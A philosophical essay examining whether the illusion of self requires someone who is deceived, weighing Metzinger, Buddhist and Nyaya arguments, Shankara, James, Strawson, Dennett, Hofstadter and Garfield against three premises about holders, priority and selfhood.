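Metzinger himself argues that whatever makes the mistake must exist. In a passage of the book that Schmidt quotes, he calls this argument the "naturalist variant of the Cartesian cogito". If a system's representation of itself exists, a physical system that generated it must also exist, even if every detail of the representation is false. He adds that naturalism needs a separate defence. The argument is close to Augustine's "if I am deceived, I am", with "the system" in place of "I".

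So the theory still has a deceived party, under a different name. Metzinger nearly says so when he talks to Marshall in *All About the Ego Tunnel*. Marshall suggests that on Metzinger's view people are self-models, and Metzinger calls this a serious misunderstanding. "You are the whole person", he says, and the whole person is the epistemic subject, who wants to know things. The self-model is only a state in that person's head, and the whole organism identifies with its content. If identifying with that content is the mistake, then the organism makes it, so in Ann's case Ann is the one who is mistaken.

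The new name still helps Metzinger answer the objection. Ann the organism is not an inner owner of her experiences, so if she is the one deceived, it doesn't follow that a self exists. He can accept the holder premise and reject the selfhood premise, as the philosophers Nagel describes do, and he doesn't need an illusion without a holder. The phrase "no one's illusion" is true if "no one" means "no self", but it conflicts with what he told Marshall if it means that no subject has the illusion.

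Metzinger sometimes seems to mean the stronger claim. In the Berkeley lecture, as *Metzinger* quotes it, he adds that strictly speaking nobody is ever born and nobody ever dies. But he accepts that organisms exist, and organisms are born and die. He is more careful in 2008, when he writes that selves and subjects are not among the *irreducible* constituents of reality. On Parfit's view, nations are not irreducible either, but they can still go to war. Similarly, a subject that consists of an organism and its states could have an illusion.

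Metzinger might also reply that only Ann's brain is mistaken. He sometimes uses "the system" to mean just the central nervous system, which he describes in the book as the real thinking thing. He could then say that Ann's brain misrepresents her but Ann herself makes no mistake, just as a shopkeeper makes no mistake merely because her till is faulty. But the till can make it seem to the shopkeeper that she has more money than she does only if she reads it. Ann's self-model is conscious, and Metzinger writes that when a person is conscious, a world exists "for her", so the misrepresentation does affect how things seem to Ann.

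## Buddhist refusals of the question and their Indian critics

When Metzinger says that the illusion of self is no one's, he is still answering the question "Who is deceived?" The Buddha refused to answer questions of that kind. In the *Phagguna Sutta*, he lists four things that nourish living beings: food, contact with the world through the senses, intention and consciousness. A monk named Moliyaphagguna asks who feeds on consciousness. In Access to Insight's translation, the Buddha replies, "The question is not correct." He explains that it would be a fair question if he had said that someone feeds on consciousness, but he hasn't. He says the monk should have asked what consciousness is a condition for.

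Moliyaphagguna then asks who has contact, who feels, who craves and who clings, and the Buddha corrects each question in the same way. Instead of "Who feels?" he recommends "What is the condition of feeling?", and the answer is contact. Feeling is a condition of craving, and craving of clinging. The next question would be "Who becomes?", but the monk doesn't ask it. Ancient commentators thought this was because he already believed that a being had come into existence, and the question would have conflicted with this belief.

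In another early discourse, *From Ignorance as a Requisite Condition*, a monk asks whose aging and death are. The Buddha replies that asking this amounts to claiming that aging and death belong to something or someone distinct from them. He likens the claim to the view that the soul is distinct from the body, and he rejects both that view and the view that they are the same. He says only that aging and death depend on birth. He adds that people stop asking such questions when their ignorance ends, which may be true but doesn't show that the questions are bad.

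Interpreters disagree about how much the Buddha denied. The translator of the second discourse thinks the Buddha dropped the question because nobody could experience what might lie behind aging or feeling, so he neither affirmed nor denied that someone was there. Ilieva (2017), in *Review of and Response to Mark Siderits's Interpretation of Not-Self*, disputes Siderits's reading of the Buddha's argument as a denial that the self exists.

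Vasubandhu thought the Buddha had refused such questions because there was no self to ask about. *The Soul theory of the Buddhists* (Stcherbatsky, 1919) translates a passage in which Vasubandhu retells a conversation between King Milinda and a monk called Nagasena. The king asks whether a living being is the same as its body. Nagasena asks him whether the mangoes on the tree in his palace are sour or sweet. The king says that there is no mango tree in his palace, and Nagasena replies that there is no living being either. Vasubandhu adds that the Buddha avoided telling one questioner outright that there was no soul, because the man might have concluded that he used to have a soul and had now lost it.

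The king can dismiss the question about mangoes because he knows what grows in his palace. Someone who dismisses "Who is deceived?" on similar grounds must already know that nobody is there to be deceived. But the objector offers the deception itself as evidence that somebody is there, and assuming that nobody is there doesn't answer that evidence. On the more cautious reading, the Buddha doesn't make this assumption, but then his refusal doesn't support the outright claim that nobody has the illusion.

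### What produces the mistake

If we correct "Who is deceived?" as the Buddha corrected "Who feels?", it becomes "From what conditions does the false impression of a self arise?" Siderits, in *Buddhist Physicalism III*, a set of lecture slides, looks for an answer in the way small children talk to themselves. A child may ask herself "Where is the box of chalks?" or tell herself "Pay attention!" She can't tell herself anything she doesn't already know, but talking to herself can still work, because the questioning tone may help her remember and the commanding tone may get a response. Once she learns to do this silently, there is both a producer and a consumer of inner speech, and Siderits suggests that this encourages people to picture the mind as a private theatre. He also thinks that the abilities children develop through inner speech help to install the "I" sense.

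An explanation like this could show why Ann has the impression of a self and what would have to change for her to lose it. The Buddha wanted to know how suffering arises and how to end it, so he needed this sort of explanation. But it leaves open whether anyone is deceived.

If a ship sinks in a storm and someone asks, "Who sank it?", we should change the question to "What sank it?", because nobody did. But if she asks, "Who drowned?", describing the storm would not answer her. "Who feeds on consciousness?" may be like the question about who sank the ship, since it presupposes that somebody is doing something. "Who feels?" and "Who is deceived?" are more like the question about who drowned. They concern whoever undergoes something, and we can know everything about what caused it without knowing who underwent it.

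A Buddhist could reply that this comparison assumes that feelings happen to someone, as drowning does. That is fair, but the Buddha's refusal was conditional. He said that if he had used the word "feels", it would have been appropriate to ask who feels. Most philosophers who deny the self write that people are deceived about themselves, which makes it appropriate to ask who is deceived. They can refuse that question only if they say that a false impression of a self arises, and never that anyone is deceived by it.

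### The Nyaya argument from memory

The philosophers of Nyaya, a Hindu school, thought the causal story was incomplete. In *Nyāya on selves*, Gilani (2018) reconstructs an argument by Vatsyayana, an early commentator on the school's basic text, which starts from the fact that desire requires memory and recognition. The shopper in Siderits's example wants a mango because it reminds her of the first one she tasted, so she has to remember that taste and recognise this fruit as the same kind. According to Vatsyayana, this requires a self that lasts from the tasting to the wanting. If one thing had tasted the first mango and another now saw the second, the one that saw it would have no taste to remember.

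Nyaya philosophers summed this up in the principle that "One person doesn't remember what another has experienced" (quoted in Das 2023, *Vasubandhu on the First Person*). Ann's neighbour may know that she fell off a swing when she was six, and may be able to picture it vividly, but he can't remember it as she does.

A later Nyaya writer, Uddyotakara, argued from the way people remember. When Ann recalls seeing the swing and hearing it creak, she recalls both as "cognised by me". *Tattva Sangraha Vol 1*, a Buddhist work that sets out his argument in order to oppose it, includes his comparison with several men watching the glances of a dancing girl. The men's separate cognitions belong together because they are all about her. Ann's likewise belong together because she recalls them all as hers, and Uddyotakara thinks this recalling would have no basis without a single self.

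This gives the objector an argument as well as the question of who is deceived. Ann could hardly believe in a lasting inner owner if she remembered nothing of her past. So if memory requires a continuing knower, nobody could make Ann's supposed mistake unless something very like the owner she believes in existed.

### Whose memory is it?

Vasubandhu discusses an opponent who asks, "If there is no Soul, whose is the recollection?" (Stcherbatsky presents this opponent as a fellow Buddhist from a school that accepted a kind of person, while Das takes him to be a Nyaya philosopher.) Vasubandhu asks what "whose" means. The opponent says it means ownership, as when a man called Caitra owns a cow. Caitra owns the cow because he can use her for milking or driving. Vasubandhu then asks where a memory's master is supposed to send it. The opponent says the master must direct it towards the thing he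 wants to remember. Vasubandhu objects that the master would then have to use the memory he already has in order to get it.

So nobody can own a memory the way Caitra owns a cow. Vasubandhu concludes that a memory has an owner only in the sense that it has a cause. He thinks a person is a stream of momentary physical and mental events, each of which helps cause later ones. As Das explains, when Ann tastes a mango, the experience leaves a trace, which her stream copies from moment to moment. The trace later produces a memory if her attention turns to mangoes, something similar prompts it, and pain, grief or distraction doesn't prevent it. According to Vasubandhu, "Caitra remembers" means only that a recollection has appeared in the stream we call Caitra.

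This also explains why Ann's neighbour doesn't remember her fall, since his stream doesn't contain the experience or the traces it left. But streams can affect each other. In Das's example, Yajnadatta tells Devadatta about blowing out the candles on his fifth birthday, and years later Devadatta seems to remember blowing them out himself. Yajnadatta's experience helped to cause this apparent memory and resembles it, yet Devadatta isn't remembering. So Vasubandhu needs a particular kind of causal connection, which he doesn't specify in detail. Parfit's account of quasi-memory has a similar gap, because it also requires the experience to cause the apparent memory "in the right way".

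The gap is awkward, but it doesn't prove that the Nyaya philosophers are right. We can often tell a footprint from a drawing of one without being able to say exactly which causal connections make the difference. The gap would support their view only if we couldn't pick out the right connection without saying that the same self had both experiences, and we can already exclude Devadatta's case because the connection there runs through Yajnadatta's storytelling.

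In *Moral Agency and the Paradox of Self-Interested Concern for the Future*, Hanner (2018) agrees with the philosopher Jonardon Ganeri that Vasubandhu's account of ownership is unconvincing, and adds that it seems to change the subject. The opponent was asking about an owner who keeps many memories for years, but Vasubandhu offers a mental event that produces one memory and is gone. Hanner suggests repairing the account by saying that the person whose stream contains this event also owns the memory. The memory then belongs to Caitra, as long as we take Caitra to be nothing more than the stream.

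Vasubandhu's opponent also asks whose the awareness of "I" is, which is very close to asking who is deceived. Vasubandhu again answers with a cause, which Das translates as "a defective mental event". Earlier thoughts of "I" have conditioned this event, and it is directed at the stream in which it occurs. It is defective because it comes with the false idea that the stream is a single lasting self. The earlier thoughts had similar causes, going back through past lives without a beginning. With Hanner's repair, we can say that the illusion belongs to Ann because her stream produced it.

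This repaired account is a good answer to Vatsyayana, since a later event can carry information about an earlier one without anything surviving unchanged between them. It also answers Uddyotakara. When Ann remembers the swing as something she saw herself, her memory may well present a single knower who was there and is here now. But the Buddhist claims that people misrepresent themselves in just this way, so the memory can't show that such a knower exists.

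### Shankara and the denier

Shankara, a philosopher of the Hindu school of Vedanta who wrote some centuries after Vasubandhu, agreed that people are badly mistaken about themselves. In his *Commentary on the Vedanta Sutras*, he says that people naturally confuse the Self, which is consciousness, with the things it is conscious of. If Ann thinks "I am tall", for instance, she is giving the Self a property of her body. Vasubandhu had used thoughts like "I am fair" and "I am thin" to argue that "I" refers to the stream, which includes a body, but Shankara treats such thoughts as examples of the illusion.

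Shankara argued that nobody can deny the Self, because whoever denies it is that very Self. A person can deny that she is her body, her feelings, her thoughts or anything else she is aware of, but each denial still needs someone to make it. In a passage on the scriptural formula "Not so, not so", translated on Sacred Texts, he takes the repeated denial to exclude all objects and leave the inward Self. According to the commentary in *Brahma Sutra*, the Self is not an object because it is the inmost Self of the knower. Shankara would therefore expect Hume to find only perceptions when he looks inside.

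Shankara's argument is stronger than it may first look. Vasubandhu held that we have no reason to believe in a self because we neither perceive one nor have grounds to infer one. Shankara can reply that the Self is not something anyone could perceive as an object, and that every search for it already involves it, so he can infer it from the fact that someone is searching.

Vasubandhu's remarks about memory suggest a reply. If "Caitra remembers" means that a recollection appears in a certain stream, "Ann denies the Self" can mean that a denial appears in one. The denial is real, and so is the stream, in whatever sense streams are real. The argument shows that every denial has a denier, as Augustine's shows that every mistake is made by someone, but not that Monday's denial and Tuesday's have the same denier.

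Shankara would insist that the consciousness in which both denials appear does not change. But the fact that a denial needs a denier is not enough to establish this. Vasubandhu accepted that people can infer things they don't perceive, such as the faculty of sight. If a blind woman faces an object and attends to it but doesn't see it, something else must be missing. Vasubandhu thought that nothing comparable shows the need for a self. Shankara's Self can't be missing from anyone's experience, so there are no cases without it to compare, and this kind of inference can't support it. Even if it exists, it is the same in everyone, so it is not the private owner that Ann believes in.

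### How "Ann is deceived" can be true

Siderits has developed the Buddhist view of persons in contemporary terms. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Buddha*, he writes that the Buddhist tradition came to distinguish conventional truth from ultimate truth. A chariot is only conventionally real. Common sense accepts that it exists, but on analysis it is a whole made of simpler things and so is not strictly real. People have a use for wheels, an axle and a pole put together in a certain way, but listing all the parts and their relations every time would be inconvenient. So, as he explains in *On Soteriological Significance Emptiness*, they use the "convenient designator" *chariot* and end up believing that chariots exist.

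On this view, "Ann" is a convenient way of talking about a long series of physical and mental events. "Ann is deceived" is true in ordinary speech because a false conviction occurs in that series. Vasubandhu made a similar point about pleasure and pain. He compared saying someone is pleased to saying a forest has borne fruit, which is true when some of its trees have. A complete list of what ultimately exists would not include the forest, Ann or a self.

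Chadha and Nichols (2026), in *Questioning the grounds for Buddhist Physicalism*, doubt that Buddhists should want to keep persons even as useful fictions. Siderits argues that the convention of thinking of ourselves as lasting persons has practical benefits. Without it, a pregnant woman would be unlikely to follow advice about her future health, a student would have little reason to do unpleasant work now, and a criminal would feel no remorse. Chadha and Nichols reply that many animals care for their young without any idea of a person. They also think that people who keep talking about lasting persons will keep the pride, hatred and jealousy that Buddhists want to remove. These are reasons to be careful with the convention, but they don't make it false that Ann is deceived.

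It is tempting to combine the two kinds of truth, and say that the illusion of self really occurs but its holder is only a manner of speaking. That would give us an illusion without a holder, and the holder premise would be false. But Siderits can't say this, because he thinks that anything made of parts is only conventionally real, and he includes conscious experiences. Ann's conviction that she has a lasting owner, which involves memories, fears and ways of talking, is at least as composite as a chariot. Chadha and Nichols disagree with him about simple sensory experiences, which they think Vasubandhu counted as real because they have effects. But they say that on his view conceptual thoughts are only conventionally real, and a belief in an inner owner is surely conceptual. (It is then hard to see how the belief could cause all the suffering that Buddhists blame on it, except in the same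 conventional sense.)

So if we speak as people ordinarily do, there is an illusion, and Ann has it. A list of only what ultimately exists would leave out both Ann and her conviction and include just the events that make up the conviction, so neither way of speaking gives us a false belief that nobody holds.

A Buddhist might answer that one of these events could be a false appearance by itself, with no one to whom it appears. Vasubandhu says that consciousness cognises an object in the sense that a bell rings, meaning that there is no agent behind consciousness, only earlier moments of consciousness that cause later ones. But if a moment of consciousness can cognise, it is a subject in Strawson's undemanding sense, though it is nothing like a self.

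The Buddha's refusal to say that anyone feels therefore doesn't refute the holder premise. A denier of the self can likewise refuse to say that anyone is deceived, but neither refusal shows that a feeling or an illusion can exist without a holder. Vasubandhu and Siderits have a better reply, which is to accept that Ann is deceived and deny that she is a self. Anyone who follows Chadha and Nichols in giving up talk of persons can't give that reply, and must either find some other holder, perhaps a single moment of consciousness, or go back to calling the question incorrect.

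## Whether the believer must exist before the belief

A single moment of consciousness would be an unusual believer because it would come into existence together with its belief. The priority premise rules out such believers, since it requires every believer to exist before the belief and independently of it. Some philosophers and psychologists have replied that a thought, or a whole system of thoughts, can help create the one who holds it. If they are right, someone can be deceived without having existed before the deception.

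### What "before" could mean

Someone who says that the holder comes before the belief may mean that the holder exists earlier, as Ann existed for several years before she had any view about inner owners. She may mean that the holder could exist without the belief, as a woman who has always had a birthmark could have existed without it. Or she may mean that the holder explains the belief and not the other way round. A candle flame and its glow begin together, and the flame can't burn without glowing, but the glow is there because of the flame.

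The holder premise says only that a belief has a holder while the belief exists, so it doesn't require the holder to exist first. Whether the holder exists first matters for the argument's next step, which infers a self from a deceived subject, because a self has to last and be distinct from its experiences.

Requiring the believer to exist earlier than the belief does little for the objector. A subject that existed for one second before its illusion would meet this requirement and would be nothing like a lasting owner. And if a god had created Ann this morning, complete with her conviction and false memories of a childhood, she would not meet it, although she would be as distinct from her conviction as she is now. Explanation matters more, because if a belief always exists because its holder does, the holder can't exist because of the belief. But little follows from this about what the holder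 is like. The holder might last no longer than the belief it explains, just as a flame explains its glow and lasts no longer than the glow.

So the objector mainly needs the subject to be more independent of its beliefs and experiences than the premise establishes. A wood can lose any one of its trees and still be a wood, but it is nothing more than trees growing together. Similarly, a subject might survive the loss of any one belief and still consist entirely of beliefs and experiences. A self is supposed to be something more than all of them together. Ann could give up her belief in an inner owner and carry on, but that doesn't show that her mind is anything more than her remaining thoughts and feelings.

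### Thinkers that last as long as a thought

The American psychologist and philosopher William James asked in *The Self*, a chapter of his 1892 textbook, whether the thinker is the passing state of consciousness or something deeper and less changeable behind it. He argued that if the thought that the pack of cards is on the table consisted of smaller ideas, one for each card and one for each table leg, the idea of the ace of spades would include no knowledge of the table leg, and nothing would know the whole fact. Similarly, if twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence, and each thinks of his word as hard as he can, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere.

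Whatever thinks the whole thought must therefore be one thing. Defenders of the soul concluded that a simple, permanent being combines the ideas. James thought that the passing thought was already one thing, with no parts to combine. He admitted that neither view explains how anything can know several things at once, so he saw no reason to add a soul.

James also thought that the experience of lasting through time doesn't require a lasting thinker. Yesterday's thought has gone by the time today's occurs, so he denied that they share any enduring substance. But both are aware of the same past, and each treats that past as its own. A series of different thinkers, each taking over the memories of the one before, would account for all the experience anyone has of being one person. Strawson quotes James's slogan for this view, "the thoughts themselves are the thinkers".

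James was less confident in *Psychology and Philosophy*, the epilogue to the same textbook, where he called his answer provisional. Whenever he tried to catch himself thinking, he found only some bodily feeling in his brow, head, throat or nose. He also doubted that consciousness, which is always changing, divides into separate states, any more than a circle has facets. If it doesn't, there may be no definite number of thinkers in an hour of Ann's life. That would make it hard to say exactly which of them has an illusion, but it wouldn't be evidence for a single thinker who was there all along.

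Strawson agrees with James about thinkers. He distinguishes three uses of "subject of experience". In the thick use, a subject is a whole human being or other animal. In the traditional use, it is something inside the human being that continues to exist during dreamless sleep. In the thin use, which Strawson prefers, a subject exists only while it is having an experience. He bets that human thin subjects last about three seconds at most, in which case Ann has a great many in a morning. He thinks each is a part of her as straightforwardly as her toe is.

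Strawson compares a thin subject to a set of party lights in the process of flashing, where the flashing of each bulb depends on the others. The set still exists when someone puts it away in a box until next year, but the lights-in-the-process-of-flashing do not. A thin subject likewise consists of brain activity and ends when that activity does.

A thin subject doesn't come before its experience in any of the three senses. It doesn't exist earlier, and it can't exist without an experience. It also doesn't explain the experience, because, as Strawson argues, whatever makes up the experience is enough to make up a subject. He suspects that subject and experience are the same thing. Ordinarily, when one thing makes up another, as bricks make up a wall, the second doesn't also make up the first. Strawson (2010), in *Fundamental Singleness*, remarks that when two things do make each other up,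 this points to their being identical. He suggests that Immanuel Kant may have been right, in a letter of 1772, to equate the existence of his thought with his own existence.

Part of this is true by definition. Strawson defines thin subjects as things that don't exist before any experience, so nobody could find one that did. He says himself that whether subjects exist when there is no experience is a matter of terminology. But the priority premise is that a holder *must* come first, and a coherent description of a holder that doesn't come first is enough to cast doubt on it.

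However, the description fits experiences better than beliefs. It covers the moment when it seems to Ann that an unchanging owner is thinking her thoughts, but not the standing conviction that she keeps overnight.

### Stories, characters and loops

Other accounts say that selves come from something longer than a single thought, such as the stories people tell about themselves. Daniel Dennett compared the self to a centre of gravity, which helps to predict when a chair will tip over but isn't a physical part of the chair. He called the self a "center of narrative gravity", the character who makes sense of what a person says about what "I" did and what "I" want. He wrote that, for the most part, our tales "spin us", meaning that the self is a product of these stories rather than their author.

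Dennett imagined a machine that writes novels but is not conscious. One of its novels begins "Call me Gilbert" and continues as Gilbert's autobiography. No Gilbert inside the machine wrote it, so a first-person story doesn't need an author who matches its hero. But anyone deceived by the novel would be a reader, not Gilbert.

Bayne holds that experience creates the self. According to Schmidt, he thinks that people's experiences seem to belong to someone at their centre, and that the self is this someone, a "merely intentional entity" that exists only as what experiences are about. Bayne compares it to Hercule Poirot, the detective in Agatha Christie's novels. Readers can follow Poirot from one book to the next, although Christie left out most of his life. Likewise, even after a night without dreams, Ann takes the someone at the centre of her experience today to be the someone at the centre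 of the experiences she remembers "from the inside". But while Poirot differs from real Belgian detectives, Bayne thinks there are no selves more real than ours, so, unlike Dennett on Schmidt's reading, he doesn't conclude that the self is illusory.

But Poirot is the subject of the novels, not someone they deceive. The object of an experience may not exist, as *From self-representation to self-acquaintance* points out, whereas whatever has the experience must exist. If a woman in an empty house hears a voice that isn't real, she must still exist to hear it. Dennett and Bayne describe how stories and experiences might produce the self that Ann believes in, but that doesn't explain who holds the belief.

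In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter calls people "self-perceiving, self-inventing, locked-in mirages". On his account, a brain develops symbols, which are patterns of activity that stand for things such as dogs and cups. It also develops an "I" symbol, which stands for the creature whose brain it is. This symbol influences what the creature does, and the results, as the creature perceives them, alter the symbol in turn. After years of this, nothing seems more real to the creature than its "I".

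Hofstadter illustrates the mirage with a box of envelopes. He once squeezed a stack of them and felt what seemed to be a marble in the middle, but found no marble when he looked. Each envelope was slightly thicker where the flaps met, and together the thick places felt hard and round. This is a good model of how something real can give the impression of a thing that isn't there. But Hofstadter, who felt the marble, was separate from the envelopes, and in the case of the self he needs the loop to be both the illusion and the one who perceives it.

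### A club that founded itself

A claim can bring into existence the thing it is about. For example, six neighbours who have swum in the same lake every Sunday for a year might form a club by declaring "We are a club". The club didn't exist before the declaration and wouldn't have existed without some such act, and the declaration explains why it exists. Yet the declaration is about the club, which can then own a boat and run up debts.

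The neighbours, however, came first in every sense. They existed earlier, they would have existed if nobody had thought of a club, and they explain the declaration because they made it. Suppose the declaration fails because the law requires a club to have seven founders. Then the neighbours are mistaken and no club exists. If the self is an illusion, Ann's case resembles this failed founding, so whoever is mistaken must be something other than the self she believes in, just as the neighbours are distinct from the club.

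Nerve cells are one candidate, since they exist before the belief and would exist without it, and nobody thinks a nerve cell is a self. But unlike the neighbours, who understood what they were saying, a nerve cell understands nothing. Even if it did, James's twelve men show that this wouldn't be enough. If someone gave the four words of "We are a club" to four people, one word each, none of them would thereby think that they were a club. James's answer was that a single state of mind corresponds to the state of the whole brain at that moment. On that view, nerve cells help to produce a believer without being earlier believers, which is what the reply to the priority premise needs.

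Ann's earlier experiences are another candidate. Vasubandhu traced each thought of "I" to previous thoughts of "I", and each of James's thinkers takes over from the last. These experiences had subjects, at least in Strawson's thin sense, so there were subjects before Ann's present thought. But the subject of her present thought need not be any of them, even if that thought depends on their earlier ones.

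The human being is the best candidate for a believer who exists before the belief. Ann was a baby before she had any beliefs about selves, she could have lived without ever forming one, and her brain and upbringing help to explain why she did. She therefore satisfies the priority premise in all three senses, at least for this one belief. But that doesn't help the objector, because a baby is not an inner owner of anything.

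### How a believer could get started

The idea that a belief helps to make its believer sounds circular. A belief can't exist until someone holds it, but if the belief makes the believer, no one exists to hold it until the belief does, so it seems that neither could begin.

That would follow if each had to exist before the other, or if each fully explained the other. But two things can depend on each other without either coming first. An opening move in chess has to belong to a game, and no game is under way until somebody makes an opening move. This isn't puzzling, because two players sitting down at a board explains both the game and the move. In the same way, activity in Ann's brain could explain both a thought and its thinker.

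M. C. Escher's *Drawing Hands*, which Hofstadter discusses in an earlier book, shows a hopeless circle in which two hands draw each other. Hofstadter points out that neither hand could have started, and that Escher's own hand, which isn't in the picture, drew them both. A self-referring loop likewise needs a brain that the loop didn't create.

Schmidt has a more specific objection to Bayne, which he takes from Zahavi. To tell a story about herself, a narrator must already experience the world from a first-person point of view and be able to distinguish herself from other things. Christie never has to establish that Poirot has experiences, because her readers take that for granted. Storytelling and reflection might therefore give Ann a character and a past, but they could hardly give experiences to something that had none.

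This is right about stories, so subjects of experience can't come from storytelling. Dennett could reply that his machine tells a story without having a point of view. But then the machine doesn't take its story to be true, so it isn't an example of anyone being under an illusion. The objection doesn't count against James and Strawson, however, because it shows that a subject comes before the story, and they deny only that a subject comes before its experience. Zahavi treats the first-person point of view as a feature of experience, so he doesn't place a subject before experience either.

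A thought that occurred alone in the universe might have a thin subject, but if Shoemaker is right that beliefs need a larger system, it couldn't be a belief like Ann's. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* takes a similar view of mental states that represent the self, distinguishing them from other states by what they do rather than what they represent. Roughly, they rationally connect a person's present states, link these with her past and future, and distinguish her from other people. A state that occurred alone couldn't do this because it would have no other states to connect.

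When Ann formed her belief in an inner owner, she already had beliefs about her mother, her bed and the swing in the garden. Whatever had those beliefs was already a believer, so her belief in an inner owner didn't create one from nothing.

The same difficulty would arise for her first belief only if beliefs had to come one at a time. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein denied this in *On Certainty*. He wrote that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions, and that "Light dawns gradually over the whole." If so, there need be no time when a child is a believer without beliefs, or when a belief exists that nobody holds. A believer usually exists before any particular belief and could survive losing it, as a wood can survive losing a tree, but it doesn't follow that she existed as a believer before all her beliefs.

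### When believing makes it true

If a thought can bring its thinker into existence, it might also make itself true, and then it would not be an illusion. Suppose Ann thinks, "There is a thinker of this thought." On Strawson's view, her having the thought is enough for there to be a thinker, so she can't be wrong. If "self" meant only the thinker of a present thought, then selves would exist and would not be an illusion.

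Ann believes much more than that. Suppose the swimmers had declared, "We are a club, and we always have been." Their declaration would make them a club now, but it couldn't change the past, so the second half would be false however sincerely they said it. Ann's belief is also about the past. Even if believing creates a thinker, a thinker that came into existence with this morning's thought wasn't there when she was six, so it can't make her belief true.

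Bayne can accept more of what Ann believes. On his account, the self at the centre of her experience today may well be the one she had when she was six, provided that her memories connect the two in the right way. But Ann thinks that her inner owner would exist even if no experience pointed to it, and on Bayne's account it would not. He would therefore say that she is right to think she has a self but wrong about what kind of thing it is, like a club member who thinks that the club would continue even if everyone resigned and forgot about it.

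The reply therefore allows for an illusion, as long as the illusion is of an unchanging, independent owner and not merely of a thinker. When Ann is thinking about this owner, the false thought may belong to a thin subject that lasts as long as the thought. The standing belief belongs to Ann, the human being, when she is asleep or busy with her washing. Neither is the owner she has in mind, so she can be wrong even if that owner does not exist.

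But on this reply, someone still has the illusion. James and Strawson think there is a thinker, which they identify with the thought. Similarly, if a tax inspector discovers that a firm's owner is also its only employee, the firm still has an owner. But he can no longer assume that the owner would remain if the employee left, just as we can't assume that the thinker would remain without the thought.

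## Whether the one who is deceived has to be a self

If someone is deceived about having a self, it follows that a self exists only if the objector adds the selfhood premise, that a conscious subject that is deceived is a self. In Ann's case, the one deceived might be the person her neighbour talks to, the living animal, its brain, or a bare awareness to which her thoughts appear. The objector has to show that whichever of these is deceived is a self.

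### The king's inference

In *Losing Yourself* (2024), excerpted from his book *Losing Ourselves* (2022), Garfield retells a story in which King Milinda reasons much as the objector does. Nagasena told the king that "Nagasena" was just a name, and that it referred neither to his body, mind or experiences nor to anything apart from them. The king replied that in that case nobody was wearing the monk's robe, nobody was talking to him, and nobody was even denying that he had a self. He thought this was absurd, so he concluded that the name had to refer to something, presumably Nagasena's self.

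Nagasena asked the king to identify the chariot he had arrived on. It was not the wheels, the axle or the pole, nor a heap of unassembled parts. Nagasena argued that it could not be the assembled parts either, because replacing one of them would then give the king a different chariot. Nor was it something separate from the parts, since no chariot would be left if they were all taken away. Yet the king had ridden a chariot. Garfield concludes that Nagasena exists by convention, as the chariot does, so the one who denied the self was a person rather than a self.

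The step about replacing a part is weak, since most people think a chariot can survive a new wheel. But Garfield can answer the king without that step, as long as a speaker could be made of many parts, none of which is itself the speaker.

Garfield takes the distinction between persons and selves from Hume and Candrakirti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher. As he reads them, both thought the idea of a simple, enduring self incoherent, but both accepted that persons are real and explained their identity by custom or convention. Candrakirti tells of a man who fears that a snake is living in the wall of his house. The man searches the house for an elephant, finds none and stops worrying. Philosophers do something similar if they refute an immortal soul and go on thinking of themselves as inner owners. The objector risks the opposite mistake of finding that there is a person and concluding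 that there is a self.

To convince readers that they believe in a self, Garfield asks them to imagine having someone else's body. He would like Usain Bolt's for 9.6 seconds, to feel how it is to run that fast. He doesn't want to *be* Bolt, because Bolt is already Bolt and Garfield gains nothing from that. He would also like Stephen Hawking's mind for long enough to understand general relativity. He thinks that anyone who can follow this takes herself to be something that *has* a body and a mind and could exchange either for another. If so, Ann the person wrongly believes that she is such a thing.

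Evan Thompson, who reviewed the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that people can imagine something without having believed it all along, and that the exercise might even produce the belief. He is right, since readers can follow a story in which a man wakes up as an insect, and nobody infers that they secretly thought this could happen. But the objection casts doubt only on how many people share Ann's conviction, not on Garfield's answer to the king.

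### Whether a conventional person can be wrong

Garfield compares persons to characters in a play. Hamlet is Danish and has a troubled relationship with Ophelia, but neither is true of Benedict Cumberbatch, an actor who has played him. Garfield also compares persons to money. The paper and ink in a twenty-dollar note are not worth twenty times those in a one-dollar note. Both notes would be worthless if people stopped accepting them, but until then their value is real. He says persons are likewise "fictional, but also factual".

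Hamlet is a poor model for someone who is deceived. He stabs a man behind a curtain, thinking it is the king, but nobody in the theatre has made that mistake. If Ann were mistaken only in this way, her illusion would just be part of a story. Money is a better model of how something conventional can be real, but banknotes have no beliefs and so can't be deceived. Ann can be deceived because, as Garfield also says, persons have biological and psychological properties.

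Convention might then settle whether Ann is the same person as the girl who fell off the swing. Nagasena described small clay lamps that burned out during the night, each used to light the next. Whether the flame at dawn is the same flame as the evening before depends partly on how we choose to speak. But how we speak doesn't determine whether anything is burning, or whether Ann is afraid of death.

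Thompson asks why persons should be like chariots when they could be more like organisms. An organism keeps itself in existence by constantly replacing the material it is made of, which makes it one thing whatever anyone calls it. A cat on an uninhabited island can mistake a shadow for a mouse and pounce on it, and the cat doesn't need a human convention to exist or to be wrong. Thompson expects Garfield to reply that Buddhists count all composite things as conventional, including animals. He answers that the dispute would then be about composite things in general rather than persons.

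The selfhood premise does no better if Thompson is right. A self is supposed to be something inside Ann and distinct from her body, but an animal with arms, legs and a digestive system is not inside Ann or distinct from her body.

The objector might say that the animal doesn't have the illusion, because something inside it does the experiencing. Olson (1998), in *There is No Problem of the Self*, gives a reason to resist this. Olson himself sees, feels and hears. If an inner subject distinct from him also sees, feels and hears everything he does, then there are two sentient beings inside his skin. If the inner subject isn't distinct from him, it is him, and he sees no reason why he couldn't be a human being.

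The objector could avoid having two subjects by saying that Ann has experiences only because her self has them, just as a car is noisy because its engine is. This view is coherent, but we can open the bonnet to confirm that a car has an engine. The objector's evidence that Ann has a self was the illusion, which is equally good evidence that a human being has made a mistake about herself.

### Zahavi's "you"

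In *Being You — Or Not*, Zahavi (2024) doubts that Garfield can speak meaningfully of a "you" or a "we" while denying that selves exist. He argues that Garfield's view cannot deal with a real other. Drawing on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, he holds that to understand the "you" properly, we must accept that selves are real and that people share a world. If Zahavi is right, a neighbour who tells Ann "You are wrong about this" is talking to a self.

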